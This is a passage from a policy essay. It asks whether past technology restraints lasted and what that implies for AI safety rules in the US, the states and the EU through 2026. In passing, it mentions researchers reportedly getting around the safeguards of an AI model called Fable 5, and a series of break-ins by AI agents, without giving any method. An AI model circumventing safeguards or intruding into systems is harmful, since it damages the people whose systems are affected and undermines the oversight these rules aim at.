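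| Organised beneficiaries | Makers of substitutes | Almost none | Weapons laboratories, in part | Few | Organic farmers, some retailers |
| Cheap substitutes | Yes for sprays; dearer but affordable elsewhere | Other weapons, already in stock | Effective but expensive | Embryo testing, for most couples | Ordinary crops |
| Checking compliance | Fairly easy | Very hard | Easy except for tiny tests | Easy at home, hard abroad | Easy for older GM crops, hard for small edits |
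| Who can block repeal | Congress, for the US phase-out | Congress, for the US criminal law only | Congress, by refusing money | Either chamber, but the rider lapses if nobody renews it | A minority of EU governments |
| Value given up | Moderate and falling | Low for the US; Soviet leaders disagreed | Low for the US | Low so far, but rising | Moderate for seed companies, low for most farmers |

When each lasting restraint began, most of those bound by it either did not badly want what they were giving up or had an acceptable substitute. These conditions were the most consistent across the cases. The policies that governments reversed often required more, such as closing working reactors or paying extra for fuel.

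Low cost alone does not protect a rule, however, as the short-lived seat-belt interlock requirement showed. All five lasting restraints mainly restricted companies, soldiers or scientists. Most voters never had to do anything to comply, so opposing politicians could not campaign against a daily annoyance.

Strong public feeling helped to start at least three of the restraints, but it had usually faded before anyone tried to remove them, much as it did after the close referendums Freitas-Groff studied. Organised groups that benefited from a restraint mattered most for the ozone treaty, where they helped to defeat an attempt at repeal. The biological weapons ban and the rider have lasted without much help from such groups.

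The exceptions limit how far this works as a recipe. The biological weapons convention has survived despite being hard to verify, though it might be fairer to say that only its text has lasted. The nuclear moratorium and the rider have lasted for years without many people who could block their repeal. The ozone treaty comes closest to having every advantage, so it is a popular model but not a typical case.

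These five cases are also a biased sample, because they were chosen for having lasted. Other restraints with the same features may have disappeared without leaving much of a record. A technique's low value can also be a result of restraint, not only a cause of it. Few companies will spend money perfecting a technique they can't sell, so it stays unsafe or unprofitable, and little is lost by keeping the rule against it.

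That protection weakens if people develop the technology in other countries. European governments loosened their crop rules after breeders outside the EU developed gene-edited plants that European farmers wanted. Congress has so far renewed the embryo rider only when American parents could not point to healthy gene-edited children born abroad.

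## How AI rules have fared when governments changed

Most of the restraints that lasted have been in force for decades, but governments and companies wrote nearly all of today's AI safety rules in 2023 or later. The US presidency has changed hands once since 2023. The new president revoked the main federal order on AI on his first day, but a small testing institute created alongside it survived. Several other rules have become much weaker without any change of government, because the people who made them changed their minds.

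### Biden's order and the institute that outlived it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order required leading AI companies to share safety test results and other critical information about their most powerful systems with the federal government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time.

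Donald Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to rescind Biden's AI executive order (Frazier 2025, *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*), and did so on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. Three days later, he told advisers to identify any agency actions taken under the old order that conflicted with his own policy (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*). Most Americans already wanted stricter rules on AI, but there is no sign that revoking the order hurt Trump politically. Companies had invested little in complying with the order, so they had no reason to defend it.

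The US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, was harder to remove. The Conference Board, a business research group, notes that the Biden administration set up the institute on the same day as the order but on a separate legal basis, so revoking the order did not abolish the institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) criticizes "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. But the centre kept the job of testing models for dangerous abilities, under voluntary agreements with developers, and was to focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

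Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, credited the institute's survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The public's role is doubtful, since few voters can have heard of so small an office. Companies had a clearer reason to support it, because it gave them one place in government to deal with and had no power to stop them from releasing a model.

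The institute has become weaker since then. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes an office with no permanent leader and $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. By August the institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

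The centre has been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump has ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A statute would make the centre more secure, and in June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to write it into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. But a law that kept the centre open would not make it publish anything unless Congress included that requirement.

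### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

The Trump administration had promised to cut rules for AI companies, but in 2026 it took more control over the release of new models than Biden had. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The White House drafted an order on reviewing such models, then postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness. Trump signed the order privately on 2 June, with a review period of 30 days instead of the 90 first proposed (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

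Under this order, number 14409, the National Security Agency uses secret tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rules out using this part to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

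Ten days later the Commerce Department showed what might happen to a developer that fell out with the government. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, an Anthropic model already on public sale. The department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

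The department lifted the shutdown after 19 days. In return, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic argued that other models on the market could already do what had alarmed officials, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that export controls had been a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

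OpenAI acted without an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these events made the review "voluntary" in name only. The Center is a liberal think tank and a critic of Trump, and two cases in one month don't amount to a settled system. But a company that has seen a rival lose its main product overnight is unlikely to treat the next request as optional.

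The administration finished its review framework in August and has refused to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether companies could also share their models with foreign governments. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, a coalition of groups from left and right asked the administration to publish it. Large companies had seen a preview, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out. This unequal access could eventually give the largest companies a reason to defend the system, much as refrigerant makers came to defend the ozone rules.

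Secrecy also makes the framework easier to change, because outsiders can't object when officials relax a threshold they have never seen. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, contrasts the framework with older export rules, which kept the government's methods of assessment secret but published thresholds such as the strength of an encryption key. Outsiders could notice and object if officials relaxed one of those published thresholds.

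The next president could cancel the June order in a day. But the export-control powers come from statutes, so a later administration could still shut down a model without a new law. The Atlantic Council article proposes that Congress require written evidence of broad, continuing harm before a shutdown, and that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence.

### The change of tone in autumn 2026

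Trump dismissed fears of extinction from AI as a hoax in mid-September, yet two weeks later he invited AI executives to the White House to sign a safety accord. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies.

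Public opinion probably contributed to this, because the midterm elections were five weeks away when Trump hosted the executives. Real incidents had also given officials a reason to act. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links the tougher enforcement to a series of break-ins by AI agents, notably one in July at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

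The change produced little that would bind this government or a later one. Trump described the approach as "tremendous self-policing", and the FTC investigation relies on existing laws. The order on terminology imposes no duties on private companies. It isn't clear that the new term will catch on. In a poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), 53% of people preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

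### Company promises

The accord of September 2026 had a predecessor in the pledges that seven companies made to President Biden in July 2023. The companies promised to test new models for dangers before release, protect them from theft and help people recognise AI-made content. More companies joined in September 2023. The pledges were meant to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Nobody cancelled them when Biden left office, but no agency ever had the power to punish a company for ignoring them.

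Companies' own safety frameworks have changed more visibly. Anthropic's 2023 framework committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with a looser one, arguing that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors went ahead. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. No government forced these changes, but they were easier to justify because no law covered every developer.

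Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page 2026 accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, although both companies had signed in 2023. Besides outside audits, the signatories agreed to have an internal team check their safeguards, to prevent their models from hacking into other systems, and to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. One company's audit may therefore be much easier to pass than another's.

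The accord is not legally binding, but other laws may give it some force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A court hearing a negligence claim might therefore ask why a developer skipped checks that its rivals had promised. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include advertising an audit that never happened. However, Crowell & Moring warn that the signatories' meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

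### California, New York and Colorado

California's legislature passed the first major American bill on catastrophic risks from AI, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over severe harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Polls conducted for the bill's supporters found large majorities in favour, while one for the California Chamber of Commerce, which described the bill differently, found more people against it than for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

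Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year to the day after the veto he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The law has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. Fines run up to $1 million per violation. The bill's supporters gave up the strictest parts of the vetoed bill, the audits and the shutdown requirement, to get a law that the governor would sign and part of the industry would accept. Anthropic endorsed it.

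New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with rules close to California's. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The new state laws have so far led to more regulation. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California has adopted laws on approving AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Outside audits and tougher duties, which legislators had removed from SB 1047 or the New York bill to get a signature, may therefore return piece by piece, since it is easier to add to a law that companies already follow than to start with a demanding one.

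In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open reservations. The legislature delayed its start, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department went to court against it. On 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled and before the law had taken effect, Polis signed a replacement that dropped much of its content and relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

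### Trying to override the states

In 2025 congressional Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Seventeen Republican governors and many child-safety campaigners objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, abandoned a compromise with the moratorium's supporters. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. This is among the clearest cases so far in AI policy where public opposition mattered, although the senators were also defending their states' powers.

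Supporters of pre-emption then tried other routes, none of which has yet removed a state law.

| Date | Move | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | Removed, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states, and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | No court ruling |
| March 2026 | White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome" national law | Not enacted |
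| July 2026 | FTC proposal to treat some state laws as conflicting with federal rules | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, with a limited bar on new state rules | Under revision |

Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that the White House delayed the December 2025 order after a draft leaked and many in Congress, including Republicans, objected. The final version limited the federal law it called for in ways the draft had not. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can make one expensive to defend, as Colorado found.

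The FRONTIER Act is the closest thing to a federal AI safety law. A Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, released a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The bill they introduced in July would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023.

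After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) questions whether industry would accept them, since companies want a national law mainly to avoid following different rules in each state. A federal minimum would protect California's law from preemption, but the bill could lose the Republican votes that a lasting law would need.

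### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding of these instruments and has the firmest legal basis. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force that August. Its rules take effect in stages. Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, began to apply in February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

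The EU AI Act's strictest rules for companies that use AI in sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit and policing, were due to apply from August 2026. By 2025, European companies were asking for a delay, technical standards were late, and politicians worried that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the national governments agreed to delay the rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The same agreement added a ban on AI tools made for creating sexual images of people without their consent.

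The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules affect a few large developers, most of them American, while the delayed rules would have burdened many thousands of European businesses. This fits the experience with other technologies, where restraints lasted better when they fell on a small group outside the electorate.

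European voters took little visible part in either decision. The elections of June 2024 moved Parliament to the right, but Ursula von der Leyen remained president of the Commission, and the pressure for delay came mostly from companies and national governments. To repeal the act, the Commission would have to propose a repeal, and both Parliament and a large majority of governments would have to agree. A delay needs the same steps but meets much less opposition, because its supporters can say they still believe in the law.

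### Few rules have met a hostile government

| Instrument | Record by December 2026 | Who can undo it | Visible part played by public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Revoked after 15 months | Any president | None in defending it |
| AI Safety Institute | Three years, renamed twice, weaker | The administration, or Congress by cutting its money | Little |
| Review before release | Six months, still secret | Any president | Little |
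| Export controls on Fable 5 | Lifted after 19 days | The Commerce Department | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force for 11 months | The state; Congress or a court could override it | Some, though polls on the earlier bill conflicted |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Replaced before it applied | The state | Little |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Applied for 16 months, enforceable for four | Parliament and governments, on a Commission proposal | Little |
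| White House accord | Two months | Each company, for itself | Probably some |

Only the first two of these have been through a change of party in the White House, and one survived while the other didn't. Two cases are too few to show whether public support helps AI rules survive. They fit the expectation that a president can easily end a predecessor's order, especially one he campaigned against, while an office with its own legal basis and industry support is more likely to be renamed than closed.

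AI policies in Britain and South Korea have survived changes of government. Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 kept it but renamed it the AI Security Institute. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024 and elected a president from the opposition six months later. The law still took effect on schedule in January 2026, though with a grace period of at least a year before any fines. Neither case is a hard test of durability, because the British institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and the new Korean president's party had helped to pass the law.

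The American midterms changed Congress but not the presidency. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators, four short of the number needed to overcome a filibuster and well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in requiring AI developers to manage the risks of their most advanced models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Newsom, who signed SB 53, leaves office in January 2027. The next president will not take office until January 2029, though Trump could drop the June 2026 order before then.

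## How far the comparisons carry over to AI

Only two American AI policies have been through a change of party in the White House, so predictions about whether others will last rely heavily on past policies for cars, nuclear power, refrigerants and embryo research. Those predictions could be wrong because these well-known cases are unrepresentative, or because AI differs from them in a way that affects whether rules last.

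### Which cases people remember

Among the books that *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) compares, Verity Harding's draws on the space race, IVF and the internet, and Waqar Zaidi's draws on aviation and atomic energy. With so many technologies to choose from, a writer can find a case to support either the view that restraint works or the view that it fails.

Studying only the policies that lasted can make a trait most of them share look like the reason they lasted. Suppose governments adopt 100 restraint policies and 30 last, 24 of which were easy to obey. Ease of compliance then looks like the explanation. But if 56 of the 70 that failed were also easy to obey, the share is 80% in both groups, and ease of compliance made no difference. Checking this requires a record of the failures.

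The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often restraint happens. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological "death dust", and nobody built a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Cancelled projects are easier to forget than arms races because they leave no weapons behind and little or no public record. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

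Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study. They are weaker evidence about durability than you might expect from their number, because some projects ended over cost or bureaucratic infighting. Maas finds only a few in which treaty commitments, public pressure or worry about risk seem to have been decisive. Also, the fact that nobody built a weapon doesn't show that a rule can survive an election.

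The opposite worry is that advocates choose cases where restraint succeeded. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing, then chooses promising ones. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, whose author discloses having joined AI protests, looked for cases of restraint that protests might have influenced. It is based on two to five hours of reading per case, so its estimate that protests raised the chance of Germany's nuclear exit by 10 to 30 percentage points is an informed guess.

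Pessimists about restraining technology also choose their cases selectively. In *The Coming Wave*, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman looks mostly at technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity, and concludes that "proliferation is the default". *Efficacy of AI Activism* objects that a delay can matter even if a technology eventually spreads. Suleyman himself gives an example of a long delay in the Ottoman Empire, which had no printing press until 1727.

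The large studies of federal programmes and close referendums largely avoid this problem, because the researchers included policies whether or not they lasted. But few of those policies concerned a new technology.

### A forecast from GM crops that failed

Europe has already tested one such comparison. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of molecules, looked likely to meet the same public opposition as GM crops. Pincock's *Avoiding a nanotech backlash* reports a warning from the British think tank Demos that companies could expect similar opposition unless public debate started earlier.

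The expected backlash against nanotechnology never came. *Not Another GMO* (Jaspers 2012) found that there were hardly any campaigns against it a decade later, and that fewer than half of Europeans knew what it was. Yet nanotechnology had much in common politically with GMOs, including uncertain risks, ethical unease, disputed benefits and unpopular industries.

Jaspers attributes the calm partly to officials who, having learned from GM crops, studied the risks early, consulted critics and regulated gradually. If that is right, the forecast failed partly because people acted on it. Nanotechnology may also have given the public less to object to than GM food did, and we can't tell from one case which explanation matters more.

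### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. These works cover the early years of a powerful technology, competition between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers.

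Hatz's main finding is that many uses of the nuclear comparison don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Some researchers borrow concepts, such as deterrence, and others draw warnings from nuclear history. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. A proposal that preserves one country's lead in any technology will probably look unfair to its rivals. The plan also shows that for a few years after a shock, governments will discuss ideas they would normally dismiss.

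The review may make nuclear history look more useful than it is. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so the review might have missed scholars who concluded that the comparison offers no guidance. Its four subjects also don't include whether rules survive a change of government.

### RAND's four technologies

Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, compared nuclear technology with three others. The ratings for genetic engineering apply to the time of the Asilomar meeting.

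| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical items that authorities can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer suggests different models depending on how AI develops. Nuclear-style controls might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that governments can track. If AI poses little risk, light oversight like that of the early internet would be enough. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to make, Vermeer suggests shared professional norms like those in genetic engineering. In late 2026, the most advanced models resemble nuclear technology while a company is training them, but they are more like encryption once somebody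 has copied them.

Encryption is the clearest example of a government trying to restrain software, and the attempt went badly. For about two decades the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Officials at first persuaded academics that national security was a legitimate concern, but that agreement broke down as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption. American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals, while determined users abroad got strong encryption anyway. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks, and within a few years the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Weak "export-grade" encryption stayed in some products and caused security problems long afterwards.

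### Differences that affect durability

Most of the restraints that lasted required people to give up something they hardly wanted. AI is already useful to many of the people who worry about it, which weakens the comparison with CFC sprays, biological weapons and GM crops. Petrol and nuclear electricity are closer matches, and Canada dropped its fuel charge and Belgium its nuclear phase-out when the cost became a political problem. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects restraint to become harder as economies, armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI.

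*Go Mobilize*, a study of the campaign against GM crops, argues that a limit on training future models would leave people with the ones they already use. California's nuclear policy supports this, since the state kept its ban on new plants while extending the life of an existing one. But this argument applies only to models that don't exist yet. Once people rely on a released model, withdrawing it is more like closing a reactor than banning new ones.

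Commercial stakes are high for AI as well. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* uses the examples of solar geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In these cases, society gave up benefits that may have been worth trillions of dollars, but it's unclear whether any one company could have collected much of that money. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt its examples. AI companies can expect to keep more of the value they create, so they have more reason to fight restrictions.

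The AI industry has also started spending on politics. In 2023, *Go Mobilize* cited as grounds for some hope that American biotech companies had spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, probably more than AI companies were then spending on AI policy. In 2026, one pro-industry network spent at least $54 million on a single election. That is about twice the biotech companies' yearly average, before adjusting for inflation, although the money went to campaigns rather than lobbying.

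AI's military importance further weakens the comparison with GM crops, because no government thought its security depended on them. Sweden's nuclear weapons programme is a better match. *Efficacy of AI Activism* describes how public opinion turned against the programme before the government formally gave it up in 1968. But Swedish leaders also doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone, so they did not see the weapons as vital to Sweden's security.

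Inspection is harder for AI than for ozone-depleting chemicals, which scientists can measure in the air, or for missiles under New START. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which fill large buildings that governments can find, but the finished model can run on a few chips. The top openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Biological weapons and encryption share this problem.

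One violation could also do more damage with AI than with most earlier technologies. The ozone treaty survived illegal CFC emissions from eastern China. AI Impacts points out that the risks of most earlier technologies grew with the amount people built, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, an AI safety rule could fail to protect people even if it stayed in force and nearly everyone obeyed it.

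The behaviour of rivals matters for the same reason. A country that requires motorcycle helmets saves lives whatever its neighbours do, and the American bar on gene-edited babies works at home without foreign help. A national limit on dangerous AI protects much less if another country builds the same system. The closer comparisons are the ozone treaty, with its trade penalties, and nuclear arms control. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under START despite deep mistrust. According to one study in Hatz's review, however, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI.

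Finally, AI may change faster than legislators revise their rules. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Consider a law that covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order and the FRONTIER Act. After three years at the slower rate, a developer could match a model at that threshold with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-seventh as many, and the law would not cover the new model. At the faster rate, the developer would need only 1/216,000 as many operations. Europe's GM rules are therefore a better guide than Britain's 14-day embryo limit. Gene editing produced plants that legislators had not planned for when they wrote the GM rules, whereas for decades no scientist could get near the embryo limit.

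*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that courts should respond to fast technological change by adapting general legal principles case by case, because forecasts are unreliable and early laws invite capture by the industries they regulate. Such principles stay useful longer than a specific number written into a statute. But courts usually act after somebody has been harmed, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Vermeer describes the underlying problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easy to change before its effects are clear and hard to change afterwards.

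### When public pressure hits the wrong target

Some people who want AI restrained would rather not draw lessons from GM crops or nuclear power. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* warns that politicians who respond to the loudest voices may pass rules that fail to address the main danger.

Some historical cases support that objection. *Go Mobilize* finds that mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep helped turn Europeans against GM food, although neither had any logical connection to it. According to AI Impacts, the Chernobyl disaster was a strong argument for better reactor design, but much of the public took it as an argument against nuclear power altogether. Because companies then built fewer plants, they learned less about building them safely. Bans on data centres could be a similar mistake. A misdirected rule may do more harm if it lasts than if Congress soon repeals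 it.

The author replies that the result depends on what worries the public, and that the campaign against CFCs combined popular support with scientific evidence. Molina and Rowland had told people which products to avoid, so the boycott reduced the emissions that caused the damage. Polls on AI are also more encouraging than the data centre votes, because voters offered a choice between mandatory safety measures and a ban preferred the safety measures.

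That reply is convincing where experts can name a simple target, which is harder to do for AI. Vermeer found less agreement about risks among AI researchers than among the geneticists of the 1970s, and no AI product is as easy to avoid as a can of hairspray. The objection is a good reason for experts to have a specific rule ready before the next alarming incident, but a weaker reason to keep the public out of the debate, because an incident will bring the public in anyway.

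### Lessons that need the least resemblance

These lessons run from the one that depends least on AI resembling the original case to the one that depends most.

1. A leader can quickly end a policy that needed only a leader's signature. This comes from constitutional law, and the end of Biden's order has already shown it for AI.
2. Policies are at greater risk when a different party takes control. The evidence covers more than 2,000 federal programmes of many kinds, though AI laws may face other dangers sooner.
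3. Rules last longer when most voters bear little of the cost. Limits on training advanced models could meet that condition, but limits on everyday use would not.
4. Governments can control equipment more easily than knowledge. This helps with AI only while dangerous models need large computing sites.
5. An industry may defend a restriction if it can sell the substitute. DuPont had other refrigerants to offer, but nobody yet sells a safe replacement for everything that more capable AI might do.
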